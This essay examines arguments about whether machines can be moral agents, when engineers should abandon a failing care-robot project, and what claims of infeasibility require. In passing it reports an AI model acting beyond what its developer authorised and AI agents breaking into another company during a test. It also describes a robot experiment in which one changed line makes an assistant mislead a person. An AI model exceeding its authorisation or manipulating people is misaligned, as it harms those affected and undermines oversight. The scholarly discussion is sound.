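The theorems about conflicting requirements apply to people as well as machines, but some philosophers have argued for a limit that applies only to machines. An engineer who reads them needs to check exactly what they claim is impossible. The ward should stop working on its robot if no machine could reliably recognise a refusal, but it could carry on if the robot would merely deserve no credit for putting the cup down.

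### Tracing the rules back to people

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (Hew, 2014) makes a philosophical argument, although its title sounds like an engineer's report on a failed project. Patrick Hew did not build or test anything. He asks whether a machine could be a moral agent, one that deserves praise or blame, and his answer depends on where the machine's rules came from.

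He starts with a mousetrap. It acts without anyone's help and follows a rule: if the pressure on the trigger passes a threshold, snap shut. Nobody thinks the trap deserves praise for catching a mouse. People designed it, built it and set it, so Hew assigns all the responsibility to them. He then generalises:

1. List everyone and everything that supplied the system's rules.
2. For each supplier that is not an outside human, list whatever supplied *its* rules, and keep going back.
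3. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.

A chain of this kind looks like

$$S \leftarrow S' \leftarrow S'' \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow S^{(n)} \leftarrow \text{outside human}$$

where each item supplied the rules of the one to its left. The mousetrap has the shortest possible chain, because people gave it its rule directly.

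Machine learning adds a step between the programmer and the machine's behaviour. A care robot that learns may revise its rules for recognising a refusal as it meets more patients, but the learning program that revises them stays as its programmer wrote it. Evolutionary programs, which breed candidate solutions and discard the worst, fail as counterexamples for the same reason, since a person specified how to breed and discard the candidates.

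To escape the criterion, a system needs at least one chain that never reaches an outside human. Hew thinks the most promising way is a loop in which a system rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting. He considers this beyond foreseeable technology, but adds, "We do not claim that the requisite setup is impossible". He therefore claims only that present technology cannot produce a moral agent. A system that escaped the criterion might still not be a moral agent, because he offers only a necessary condition.

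A reviewer asked Hew whether responsibility might dwindle over many generations of machines building machines. Hew answers that a mousetrap made at the end of a long line of machines is still the same mousetrap. It deserves no more praise than one made by hand, so people cannot escape responsibility by adding machines. This seems right, and it would matter to a company whose robot was built in an automated factory.

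### Would the criterion excuse people too?

Children get many of their rules from other humans, their parents, so the criterion, taken literally, would excuse anyone who simply does what her parents taught her. Hew replies that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so at least one chain leads back to her and never ends. Adults do reconsider what their parents taught them, but Hew asserts this reply without arguing for it. He divides a learning machine into the rules that change and the fixed program that changes them, then traces the program to its author. We could divide a person the same way, into her habits and an inherited capacity to learn that she never chose.

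One possible difference between a human and a robot is that the human's capacity to learn came from evolution, which is not an agent. Drawing on this difference, Gudmunsen (2023) holds in *Artificial Moral Agency* that nobody is responsible for an action if its "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. Parents who decide to have a child don't choose the child's genes, so their decision isn't the source of what the child does at forty. A designer who gives a robot its function usually is the source of what the robot does.

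The intuition behind this comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A being called Diana can predict the whole future. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will do exactly what she wants. Ernie reasons as well as anyone, yet many people feel he isn't responsible for what he does. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson disagree, because they think responsibility depends on what a person is like now, not on how he became that way.

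Gudmunsen's condition has an awkward consequence, which he accepts. Suppose scientists secretly replace a woman's values overnight, and a freak electrical field does the same to another woman. On his view, the second woman is responsible for acting on her new values and the first is not, although both wake up with the same mind and neither had any say in the change. If the first woman is excused because she had no say, the second should be excused too. Everyone might then be excused, since none of us had a say in how evolution shaped us.

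The mousetrap example also doesn't show that the origin of a system's rules matters. A mousetrap has no feelings, understanding or choices, and the lack of any of these could explain why it deserves no praise. If lightning fused some scrap metal into a working trap, the trap wouldn't trace back to a human, and we still wouldn't praise it. Hew's criterion is consistent with this, but so are the other explanations. His conclusion that people are responsible for today's machines is easier to accept than his explanation of why.

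### What was foreseeable in 2014

AI systems now help build their successors, under human supervision. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, AI agents devised the methods for training smaller models. The chain behind one of those small models is longer than the chains of 2014, since it runs back through the agent and the agent's underlying model, but it still ends in outside humans, the people who trained that underlying model.

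Hew requires a loop, in which a later system goes back and rewrites an earlier one. A chain of AI systems that each only built the next would not satisfy him, however long it was. But whether there is a loop depends on what counts as one system. If every released model is a separate system, there is only a chain. If a company's model and its successors count as one system that keeps updating itself, that system already supplies some of its own rules, much as an adult does.

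Hew also offers a practical warning sign, which is that a system has rewritten its components so thoroughly that nobody can attribute them to a human. Developers move closer to this point whenever they hand over another part of the work. His conclusion about responsibility still holds as long as people set the goals, approve the methods and decide what to release. His forecast is less secure, because in 2014 nobody knew how to build a system that could usefully redesign its own training, whereas today developers' choice to stay in charge is part of what prevents it.

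Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, make a related argument that doesn't depend on a forecast. They say that a machine can choose only the means to a goal, never the goal, because it cannot depart from its algorithm. This confuses following a program with following its makers' intentions. GPT-6.1 Astra ran exactly as its code and training determined, and it still did things that OpenAI had not authorised. That didn't make it a moral agent, but it shows that a machine can follow its algorithm and still pursue something its designers never chose.

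### Can anyone write good judgement down?

Some arguments do concern behaviour. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can turn moral judgement into a set of rules for a computer to follow.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, develops this objection with a care robot very like the ward's. A patient refuses his medicine, and the robot has to decide whether to tell his family. A written rule would have the form

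$$F_1, \dots, F_n \rightarrow A$$

where each $F$ is a type of morally relevant feature and $A$ is an action. But the right answer depends on whether the patient is thinking clearly and on whether his family is overbearing, and families can be overbearing in endless ways. A designer could write "if the family is appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else.

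The claim, then, is that every set of rules gets some case wrong:

$$\forall R\ \exists c:\ R \text{ is wrong about } c$$

This could be true of a set of rules that goes wrong once in ten thousand cases, which would easily meet the ward's 99% requirement. The ward also avoided the hardest question, whether to involve the family, by specifying that the robot call a nurse, who can decide.

The argument also doesn't obviously apply to learned designs. A neural network is a set of rules in the sense that a computer carries it out step by step, but nobody has to list the morally relevant features for it, because it extracts its own from pictures and sound. Graff accepts this but raises a separate objection, that any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many patterns. People usually learn the intended pattern because they share a biology and an upbringing with their teachers, and so find the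 same things similar. A network doesn't share these. For example, a robot trained to stop a confused patient from buying food that contains gluten may instead have learned to react to anything shaped like bread. It would then also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when the shop begins to stock it.

Graff allows that a learned machine might behave as well as a good person, but says we could not reliably predict this in advance. We can judge people by more than their record of good decisions, since we can ask for their reasons, correct them and see whether they understand. Graff says we cannot ask a network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. That is true of a network that only labels images, but we can ask a language model, and it will answer in words. The answer may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, so engineers would still have to test whether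 a correction carries over to new cases. The problem is less hopeless than Graff suggests because they can run such tests.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection from Purves and colleagues applies even to a weapon that never chooses a wrong target. They argue that acting rightly requires acting for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. One of their examples is a racist who joins a just war to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group but obeys every rule of war. Most of us would still object to sending him. They think we would also be uneasy about sending a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations.

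The racist soldier is a poor comparison because his hatred is what disturbs us, and a machine does not hate anyone. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but he makes us uneasy partly because we expect him to behave badly when nobody is looking. If we could be certain that he never would, we would have less to object to, though perhaps still something.

Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for instance if autonomous weapons made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept that a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians would be an improvement because it would spare civilians, even though, unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. So the objection gives a reason not to use a machine for certain jobs, but it doesn't imply that the machine would do them badly.

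Philosophers disagree about whether machines can act for reasons. Purves and colleagues say that taking something as a reason for an action requires attitudes that no AI has, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the action. Gudmunsen argues that beliefs and intentions are whatever internal states play the right part in producing behaviour, and that many artificial agents already have them. If he is right, researchers might learn whether a robot withdrew the cup *because* the patient refused by examining which internal states led to the movement.

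### Feeling, remorse and a life of one's own

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel. She compares algorithms to the "zombies" of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but have no experiences. On her view, something that has never felt pain doesn't understand what it means to inflict it, and something that feels nothing cannot value anything.

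Gudmunsen replies that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. He limits this point to non-humans, because we do know that other humans are conscious, whereas consciousness in non-humans is much harder to establish. But this shows only that we don't check for consciousness before we call something a moral agent. Agency could still depend on something that our everyday judgements never test, just as people could recognise gold long before anyone knew what it was made of.

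A different claim is that a machine without feelings will *behave* worse. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which are indispensable when people make moral decisions. But a machine might not need the same capacities to reach the same decisions, just as a nurse who has never had a kidney stone can still tell that a patient with one is in agony.

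Robert Sparrow's "Why machines cannot be moral", also from 2021, concerns moral authority. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) summarises his main example, in which Adam has to make an end-of-life decision for his father and asks an AI app what to do. We feel that Adam shouldn't hand over such a decision. Sparrow thinks that the answer to a real dilemma depends partly on who faces it, and that advice carries weight because of the adviser's character and history. He also considers remorse essential to moral agency.

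Gogoshin changes the example so that Adam is too distressed to decide and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin but finds that flippant. He would ask the person who knew his father best, but realises that he is that person. So he turns to an AI called Hal, which has observed him for long enough to predict most of his choices. Asking Hal no longer seems wrong, and Adam remains responsible for the decision. Gogoshin adds that we can take a moral message on a tea towel seriously without knowing anything about its author.

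The tea towel reply works when we can judge the advice ourselves, but Adam asked because he can't. Hal also predicts what Adam would choose given his values, which isn't quite the same as knowing what Adam should do. Gogoshin makes the better point that most moral mistakes in ordinary life come from weakness of will, selfishness and inattention rather than from dilemmas. A machine that follows its own good advice might avoid many of these mistakes. The ward's robot doesn't need moral authority in any case, because patients don't ask it how to live.

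### Asking only for reliably right decisions

Many people who work on machine ethics accept that their machines are not full moral agents. Graff describes their aim as a "functionally moral system", one that does the right thing reliably enough in a certain range of situations without being a full moral agent. Such a system must also be disposed to do the right thing in situations it hasn't yet faced, since a machine can build up a good record by luck.

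Graff doubts that any machine built with foreseeable technology will do this across the whole of human life, but he thinks rule-based or hybrid designs may do so in limited areas where designers can list nearly all the features that could matter and write exceptionless rules for them. His example is triage after a disaster, when there are too few resources to treat everyone at once. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for triage, partly because people want the choice to be impersonal.

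Not every public decision is suitable for checklists and algorithms. It is hard, for example, to write a rule that separates fraud from an honest mistake. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent mistakes on forms. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider each family's case.

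Sison and Redín object to calling any such machine ethical. They say that a cash machine that pays out the right sum is reliable, not honest, and that expertise in one area isn't moral agency, which covers every area of life. They may well be right about the words, but a hospital that called its robot "reliable" instead of "ethical" would still want to know how often it pressed medicine on someone who had refused.

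### Why a failed prototype is not evidence about agency

The arguments differ in what they deny, and so in what could count against them.

| Argument | What it denies | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hew's criterion | Agency | Against the forecast, a system that rewrites its own rule-making parts; against the criterion, only argument |
| Judgement is not a set of rules | Right behaviour by rule-based designs in every situation | Success on varied cases that critics choose, though no finite test would settle it |
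| Learning from examples is unreliable | Good grounds for trusting a learned design | Repeated tests in which corrections carry over to unfamiliar cases |
| Right reasons | Agency | No test of behaviour; perhaps a study of internal states |
| Sentience | Agency | Argument, or an agreed test that found sentience in a machine |
| Life and character | Moral authority | Only argument |

In an online experiment, Scheutz and Malle compared how people evaluated a robot's decision and a human's in a version of the trolley dilemma, a choice about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Such results help engineers build robots that people will accept, but if most participants blamed the robot, that wouldn't show that it deserved blame.

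A prototype's failure is evidence that machines cannot be moral agents only if failure is more likely when that claim is true than when it is false. The arguments about agency give no reason to expect any difference. If the wheeled robot in Bristol had saved somebody on all 33 runs, Hew would still have traced its rules to the people who wrote them. He says that a machine with an imposed algorithm is not a moral agent "regardless of how well it performs". The 14 runs in which it saved nobody don't support his view either, because moral agents often behave badly. We can blame a nurse for forcing tablets on a patient precisely because she is a moral agent.

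A design's failure is relevant to these arguments only if someone adds a premise that connects moral agency to performance, for example, that only a being that can feel pain can reliably recognise it in others. Given that premise, a robot that kept missing signs of pain would be some evidence for the sentience argument, but only after its engineers had ruled out ordinary faults, such as a camera pointed too low.

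## When to stop, and what engineers may then claim

After several failures, a team has to decide whether to try again and, if it gives up, what to tell other people about the goal. A team can have excellent reasons to stop even when its goal is still fairly likely to be reachable, because that decision depends on the resources another attempt would take and how much success would be worth. A claim that the goal is unachievable depends only on the evidence.

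### When another attempt pays for itself

Suppose each attempt costs $C$ and a success is worth $V$. Let $s$ again be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the goal is reachable, and let $p_n$ be the probability that the goal is reachable after $n$ failures, from the updating formula. The next attempt pays for itself if

$$V \times p_n \times s > C$$

If the goal was as likely to be reachable as not before anyone tried, this becomes

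$$\frac{V}{C} > \frac{1}{s}\left(1 + \frac{1}{(1-s)^n}\right)$$

The table shows how many times $C$ a success must be worth.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Before any attempt | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 201 | 205 | 211 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 21 | 27 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 66 | 2,050 |

A team with a 10% chance per attempt and a success worth $30C$ should stop after seven failures, when the goal is still 32% likely to be reachable. If it then declared the goal unachievable, it would be wrong nearly one time in three. Even after ten failures, the goal is 26% likely to be reachable, and a success worth more than about $39C$ would justify an eleventh attempt.

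A team with a 1% chance per attempt and a success worth $100C$ should never start, even though no attempt has failed yet. If the chance per attempt is 50% and success is worth the same, the team should stop after six failures. By then the goal is only 1.5% likely to be reachable, so the team could also say with some confidence that present technology cannot meet it.

A team that treats every value of $s$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs a success to be worth $(n+2)^2$ times the cost after $n$ failures, which is $4C$ at the start and $144C$ after ten.

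The calculation counts a failed attempt only as evidence that the goal may be unachievable, but engineers often also learn how to do better next time. Suppose the team with $30C$ at stake has failed seven times. An eighth attempt on its own would lose about $0.03C$ on average. If its failure would reveal a fault whose repair raises the next attempt's chance to 40%, the two attempts together would gain about $2.5C$ on average. A team can easily fool itself with this reasoning, since almost any failure can seem to have taught something, so it should name the fault it expects to find before it spends the money.

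The calculation also ignores harm during testing. Adding this harm to $C$ would help, but the total wouldn't show that patients suffer the harm while the hospital or the manufacturer gets much of the benefit. The ward could avoid most of the harm by having nurses play the patients, at least until the robot stops making obvious mistakes.

Finally, $C$ should include the good the money could have done elsewhere. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan discuss a suggestion by the philosopher Ryan Tonkens that the billions it might cost to develop moral machines could do more good in health care or education. They reply that nobody expects every area of research to prove that it is the best use of its funds. This is a fair defence of a whole field, but a hospital with a fixed budget has to choose between competing uses of its money.

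### What each claim needs

Once a team has stopped, it can look for the strongest of the four claims that its evidence supports.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This implementation failed | A test against a specification written beforehand, with enough cases to rule out bad luck | A disappointing demonstration | A mistake in the test |
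| This architecture cannot meet the goal | A reason that covers every build of this type | Several failed builds with the same fault | One build of this type that passes |
| Present technology cannot meet the goal | A dated survey of rival designs, and a limit on something they all need | One team's failures, or experts who agree but give no reasons | Any system that passes the same specification |
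| No system can meet the goal | A proof whose assumptions hold for the goal as specified | Any number of failures | A flaw in the proof or a false assumption |

Suppose the ward tests a robot that listens but has no camera. In 200 refusals it makes 14 mistakes. Three times it mishears a patient, and 11 times it presses a dose on someone who refused without speaking. A robot that met the 99% requirement would make about two mistakes, and fewer than one such test in a million would produce 14 or more, so the team can safely say that this implementation failed.

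A robot that only listens can't detect a silent refusal, but engineers can't conclude from this that no such robot can do the job. It could treat every silence as a refusal, withdraw the cup and call a nurse. It would then respect every silent refusal, and it might well pass because the ward's specification never required it to deliver any medicine, even though many patients who wanted their medicine would have to wait for it.

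The argument works if the ward adds that requirement for, say, 95% of the doses that patients accept. Suppose half the patients who accept a dose also say nothing, and the two kinds of silence sound alike. Then no way of responding to silence can meet both requirements, however good the microphone is. The team can now say that this architecture cannot meet the goal on this ward, because the argument also applies to versions the team never built.

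Next the team adds a camera, and the new robot makes five mistakes in 200 refusals. A robot that met the 99% requirement would do at least that badly about one time in twenty, so the result is discouraging but doesn't clearly show that the new implementation falls short. It is far from showing that present technology cannot meet the goal, because the team has tried only one design with a camera and surveyed nobody else's. Nobody has offered a proof that every possible system would fail to meet it, either.

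### Who has to prove what

Often nobody can prove whether a goal is reachable, and what should happen then depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) place that burden on the people who want to build moral machines. They examine the usual reasons for building them, such as preventing harm and earning public trust, and find none good enough. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, while academics go on studying the subject.

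They set aside whether anyone can build such a robot. They want machine ethicists to prove that the robots would be worth having, so a working prototype wouldn't satisfy them.

It makes sense to treat research and sales differently because their mistakes hurt different people. A laboratory that wrongly believes its goal is reachable wastes time and money, but a hospital that wrongly believes its robot meets the specification makes patients swallow tablets they refused, though they never agreed to take part in an experiment. In research, anyone who claims that a goal is unachievable should have to prove it, because the claim would end the search. A company that sells a robot for use on the ward should have to prove that it meets the specification, not just point out that nobody has shown it can't.

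*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* concedes that talk of risks is always speculative, but adds that the promise of scientific success is speculative too. This is worth remembering when a company demands hard evidence of danger but has none for the benefits it hopes for.

Even supporters of machine ethics disagree about using the machines it produces. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins, mostly in separate replies. All eight think the scientific study of moral machines has considerable value. Winfield sees it as a way to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to make moral decisions, but only in situations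 their designers have set in advance. He would keep this ability out of surgical robots, where it might interrupt an operation. Susan and Michael Anderson want people to stay involved where there is no agreement about what is right.

Research should face the lighter burden only while it can't hurt outsiders. A trial with real patients exposes them to much the same mistakes as selling the system would, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

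### Professional codes

An engineer may have to warn her client long before she can prove anything. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, last revised in 2019, requires engineers to tell clients or employers when they "believe a project will not be successful". This duty depends on her belief about the project, which may be very different from her belief about the goal. After ten failed attempts, each with a 10% chance of success if the goal is reachable, the next attempt has only a 2.6% chance of success, although the goal is 26% likely to be reachable. She should tell the hospital both figures so that, if it still decides to pay for another attempt, it does so knowing the odds.

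Several other rules in the code bear on how she reports a failure:

- Her reports must be objective, include all the relevant information, and carry the date when that information was current.
- She must acknowledge her errors and may not distort the facts.
- She must disclose any conflict of interest that could influence her judgement, such as owning shares in a company that sells a rival design.
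- She may give technical opinions in public if she knows the facts and is competent in the subject.

The date matters most for a claim about present technology. The rule about competence limits how far an engineer can generalise. A roboticist who has studied her robot's logs can explain why it missed silent refusals, but that work doesn't qualify her to claim that no machine will ever be a moral agent.

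NSPE also forbids engineers to reveal a client's confidential business affairs or technical processes without consent. A hospital or manufacturer could therefore keep a useful failure secret. The simplest solution is for the team and its client to agree, before work starts, on what the team may publish if the project fails. If a client overrules an engineer's judgement and lives are at risk, the engineer must notify the client or employer and any other appropriate authority.

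Computing has similar rules. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, professionals should fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". On the ward, those parties surely include the nurses who will work beside the robot. The code also prohibits deliberately misleading claims, and telling a hospital that something can't be done can mislead it as badly as telling it that a system works. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system, according to a passage of the code quoted in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*.

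An early version of the *Code of Ethics* of IEEE, an association of electrical engineers, asks members to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates from available data", and later versions keep almost the same words. "From available data" is a good test of a claim that a goal is unachievable. The 14 mistakes on the ward are data about only one robot, so on their own they don't show that every other design would fail.

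### What a standard and a law add

IEEE also published a standard in 2021, IEEE 7000, for handling ethical concerns during design. A team that follows it asks the people affected what they value, turns the answers into ethical requirements, and designs the system to reduce the risk of violating them. The team must keep a record that links each step to the one before. The standard describes a process and sets no pass mark, so a team that can't meet a requirement must still decide what to do. But a reviewer with access to the record should be able to find out whether the team weakened the requirement and what reason it gave.

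Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems, which may well include a robot that gives patients medicine. Once the article's duties apply, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The Act doesn't define this phrase, but it also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the phrase most naturally means something close to "as far as present technology allows". A provider could hardly justify leaving a risk in place by showing that its own design had failed, or that a better sensor would have reduced its profits.

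Infeasibility also doesn't free the provider to sell the robot anyway. If design can't eliminate a risk, the provider must add suitable controls, give users the information they need, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, if no available robot can detect silent refusals, the provider could have a nurse present at every dose, but that would leave little reason to buy the robot. If the provider can't make the risk acceptable, it must keep the robot off the market.

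### Changing one line of code

A team may also abandon a goal because it succeeded and didn't like what the success made possible. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, describe an experiment based on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two spots on the floor of a small arena served as buttons. Pressing one earned a reward and pressing the other a penalty. A NAO humanoid, standing in for a person, walked towards one of the buttons without knowing which was correct. A second NAO, the assistant, did know. About once a second, it went through these steps:

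1. It worked out from the direction of the person's walk which button she was heading for.
2. It simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed.
3. It scored where she and the assistant would each end up.
4. It carried out the action with the best total, provided that the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

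The score depends on the final distance $d$ from the incorrect button:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

With $d$ in metres, someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08 and someone a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code then combined the person's score and the assistant's into a total. The researchers ran the experiment with three versions of that line.

| Version | Total | If the person heads for the correct button | If she heads for the incorrect one |
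|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_{\text{person}}$ | Leaves her alone | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | $q_{\text{assistant}}$ | Goes for the correct button itself | Goes for the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | $-q_{\text{person}}$ | Points to the incorrect button | Leaves her to lose |

The aggressive version gains nothing for itself. It makes her lose by using the same prediction that let the ethical version help her.

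The trick works only on someone who follows the robot's advice, as the researchers had programmed the stand-in to do. A real person would probably stop listening after losing a few times. But one piece of bad medical advice could be enough to harm someone, and people would have good reason to trust a robot that had always helped them before.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot prevent this kind of misuse by themselves. A robot could check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if they had changed, but a determined designer or hacker could get around the check. They therefore call for laws and regulation, but still support building ethical robots.

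In 2013 Winfield wrote on Robohub that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the hazards. He is less sure in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018). He worries that a manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, that an owner or technician might choose dangerous settings, and that hackers might change the rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars. He thinks explicit ethics makes robots especially easy to turn into weapons, because a small number of rules controls so much of what they do. He has "very serious doubts" about putting ethical decision making into robots whose mistakes can kill people.

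He would prevent dangerous settings by fixing the rules permanently, so that neither users nor technicians could change them. On the ward, this would stop a careless technician from switching off the rule about refusals, but it would also stop the staff from correcting mistakes in that rule.

Winfield's worry is strongest when engineers give a robot the ability to predict people only so that it can behave ethically. If they leave out the ethical rules, they can leave out the prediction too, which gives an attacker less to exploit. But many machines need to predict people anyway, to drive among them or talk to them. Taking the ethical rules out of such a machine would leave the dangerous ability in place and remove one restraint on it.

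The ethical version did what its makers wanted, so Winfield's doubts are not about feasibility. A team that stops for reasons like his should state them. If it says instead that the goal was unachievable, others may try again without learning of the danger.

### Are safe machines enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think engineers already have better ways to protect people than giving machines moral reasoning. Engineers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. A machine can also work in a life-or-death setting without making the moral decision. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator decides what to do.

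Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe. They think a machine needs more than safety when it could prevent harm by stepping in, must weigh one person's safety against another's, or faces a conflict between safety and something else that matters. For example, a robot designed purely for safety might try to ensure that every patient takes every tablet, whatever the patient wants. Even in these cases, they would let the machine decide only where passing the decision to a person would be too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

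The ward's specification falls between the two positions. It protects refusals, which a purely safe robot might ignore, but the staff did the moral reasoning when they wrote it, and the robot passes hard cases to a nurse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call this a safe robot, and Formosa and Ryan could call it a very limited moral one. Their disagreement would matter much more if a patient refused insulin when the nearest nurse was an hour away.

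Engineers who give up on building moral reasoning into a machine still make a moral choice when they decide how it will behave. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to know what a moral machine should do. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser cannot take her danger into account. That is true, but a car designed to assess her danger might often get it wrong. An override button that also calls the police could help her more than either design.

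A team can also keep the goal but simplify the setting. In later work, Robbins proposes "envelopment", which means building a controlled space around a machine, as a dishwasher does for washing dishes. Formosa and Ryan object that keeping driverless cars in special zones could make people less safe overall, because humans would still drive everywhere else. This is less of a problem on a ward. The robot that only listens could serve just the patients who have agreed to answer aloud, while nurses look after the others. It might then meet its specification without a camera.

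Formosa and Ryan also answer the claim that nobody can build moral machines. They point out that computers became expert at Go although people struggled to write down how experts play, and that many experts expect human-level AI. Go is a poor comparison because its rules determine who has won, and the experts' forecast is only as strong as the reasons for it. Formosa and Ryan's most convincing example is a simpler machine, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane when a crash is unavoidable and swerves towards the smaller group. Engineers could probably already build one. Formosa and Ryan call this design simplistic and treat the question of whether anyone *should* build it separately.

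Sison and Redín observe that supporters described moral machines as imminent in the mid-2000s and that none had appeared fifteen years later. This is weak evidence about what engineers can do, because they don't count any machine that follows an algorithm as moral. Their argument that the use of such machines isn't inevitable is more persuasive. A government that owns landmines has no duty to lay them, and people can likewise decide not to use a moral machine that works.

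### Running out of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked for years on how to make AI systems that are far more capable than people act as people would want. In 2017 it began a new line of research and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that its senior researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. MIRI had not yet given up on the goal, and said it would look for other approaches.

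In January 2024 MIRI went further. It now thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed before companies built such systems, so it prioritized policy and public communication over research and argued for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI.

MIRI's judgement differs from each of the four claims because it involves a deadline that depends on what other people do. If governments slowed development enough, researchers might reach the goal in time without working any faster. MIRI's change of priorities therefore makes sense if its judgement is right. The change would have made much less sense if MIRI had concluded that no system could ever meet the goal, because a delay would then only postpone the problem.

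The failure of the 2017 research is weak evidence for the 2024 judgement, at least for outsiders. MIRI published too little of the research for them to tell whether the approach had a basic flaw or only this attempt failed. Instead, they have to assess MIRI's more general arguments about how hard the problem is and how fast companies are moving.

### What to write down after a failure

A useful failure report lets someone who wasn't there check the team's claim and try something different. For the robot that only listens, it could look like this:

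| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Respect at least 99% of refusals, spoken or silent, and deliver at least 95% of accepted doses, with the television on |
| Fault found | The robot cannot tell a silent refusal from silent acceptance |
| Repairs tried | A better microphone, which didn't help with silence, and treating silence as refusal, which withheld too many doses |
| Claim made | No robot that only listens can meet this specification on this ward |
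| What would reverse it | A microphone that can pick up the sound of a patient turning away, or a ward where nearly everyone answers aloud |
| Reason for stopping | The money ran out before a larger test of the version with a camera |

The report should also give the dates of the tests, the number of cases and every result, including those from repairs that made things worse. It should include the specification as it stood before the first test, along with any later changes. In this example, the team added the requirement to deliver medicine after the first robot had failed, and a reader would need to know that.

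The team can look for the fault by checking the robot part by part, from the specification to the choice of action. If they don't find it, they should say so and claim only that this implementation failed. Saying that the cause is unknown is more useful to the next team than a confident guess, which might lead them to replace a part that worked.

The entry on what would reverse the claim is the hardest to write honestly, because the team has to describe how it could be wrong. If the team can't think of anything that would change its mind, it has probably claimed too much, unless it can prove the claim.

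The reason for stopping needs its own entry so that nobody mistakes a shortage of money for a technical limit. A hospital with more money could then start with the larger test of the robot with a camera.
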